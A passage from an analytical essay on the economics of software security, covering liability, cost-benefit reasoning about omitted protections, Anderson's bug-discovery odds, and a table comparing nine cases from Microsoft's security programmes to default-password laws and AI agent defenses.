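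Proving who caused a loss is also difficult. In the Snowflake thefts, the company and its customers shared responsibility. The victim of a botnet might have to sue the makers of 200,000 cameras that each contributed a tiny part of the attack. A safe harbour based on documented procedures could reward paperwork more than better software. Liability would work best for specific, well-understood failures, such as shipping every unit with the same password, because a court could decide those cases without judging all of a company's practices. The EU's new product liability rules will test part of the idea.

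### When insecurity is worth tolerating

Leaving out a protection can make sense for society as well as for the software maker. Suppose a protection costs £1 million and would prevent £600,000 of losses. Omitting it saves society £400,000. If it would instead prevent £3 million of losses, of which the maker would bear £500,000, the maker still saves money by omitting it, but society loses £2 million. We therefore can't tell from the maker's decision alone whether society gains or loses.

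Anderson used a hypothetical product to show how little some security spending achieves. The product has a million bugs, each of which takes a billion hours of testing to find on average. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year finds about one. A defender who tests for 10 million hours finds about 10,000, so there is only a 1 per cent chance that the attacker's bug is among them. (Anderson gives 100,000 bugs and 10 per cent, but his assumptions lead to the lower figures.) Given those odds, a maker could reasonably decide not to hire more testers. Anderson added that a new compiler might remove half of the serious bugs at once and would be a much better thing to buy.

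Security rules also have drawbacks that don't appear in a security budget. An architect at a German financial company told Mattukat and colleagues that 2,000 pages of security guidelines limited what the company could offer customers. People in experimental fields such as quantum computing told Hermann and colleagues that a product has to work before anyone can usefully secure it. Certification burdens small firms the most, so a badly designed mandate could protect large companies from competition.

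These objections are stronger against long procedural requirements than against specific ones that take little work to meet. Giving each camera a unique password delays a product very little, and nobody has shown that the UK's ban on shared passwords kept a useful device off the market. Google's experience suggests that safer tools can save time when writing new code. But a product that few people use may not need the same protections as one that runs a hospital.

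### The nine cases compared

Google came closest to avoiding the problems in Anderson's theory because it both paid for safer languages and libraries and benefited from them, with fewer repairs and fewer withdrawn changes. Other companies often received only part of the benefit of what they paid for, and they usually acted after an embarrassing attack or because a law required it. Outsiders found narrow changes, such as a password rule or a default in open-source code, much easier to check than company-wide programmes, where the maker chose what to measure.

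| Case | Who paid | Who gained | Could outsiders check it? | What forced it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's security programmes | Microsoft, and customers whose programs broke | Microsoft's customers | Partly; most recent figures are internal | Worms in 2001; stolen email and an official inquiry in 2023–24 |
| Google's languages and libraries | Google | Android and web users, and Google's own developers | Partly, through Android's public bulletins | No single event; Google found training and bug-hunting inadequate |
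| Login steps and Office macros | Makers, and customers who had to change old programs and files | Account owners, Office users and people who rely on them | The setting, yes; its effect, only partly | Account takeovers, the Snowflake thefts and years of macro attacks |
| Default-password laws | Device makers and importers | Device owners and strangers whom botnets attack | Yes for printed passwords; hidden accounts need expert tests | Laws passed after Mirai |
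| US voluntary pledge | Signers, as much as each chose | Some customers, and signers' reputations | Some goals, such as CVE records | Publicity and government persuasion |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Makers, and probably buyers through prices | Buyers in the EU, if makers comply | Inspectors can test products; most makers assess themselves | Law |
| Defaults in AI tools | Developers, and users whose older files or settings stopped working | Users who never change a setting | Yes, where the code is public | Published attacks and exposed servers; official guidance was voluntary |
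| Agents that resist prompt injection | Developers, and users who lose some functions | Users and the people whose data agents handle | Partly; outsiders can attack an agent but seldom see its design | Demonstrated attacks |
| AI that finds flaws | AI companies, software makers and volunteer maintainers | Users who install the patches | Partly; many findings stay secret until patched | Fear that attackers would soon have the same tools |
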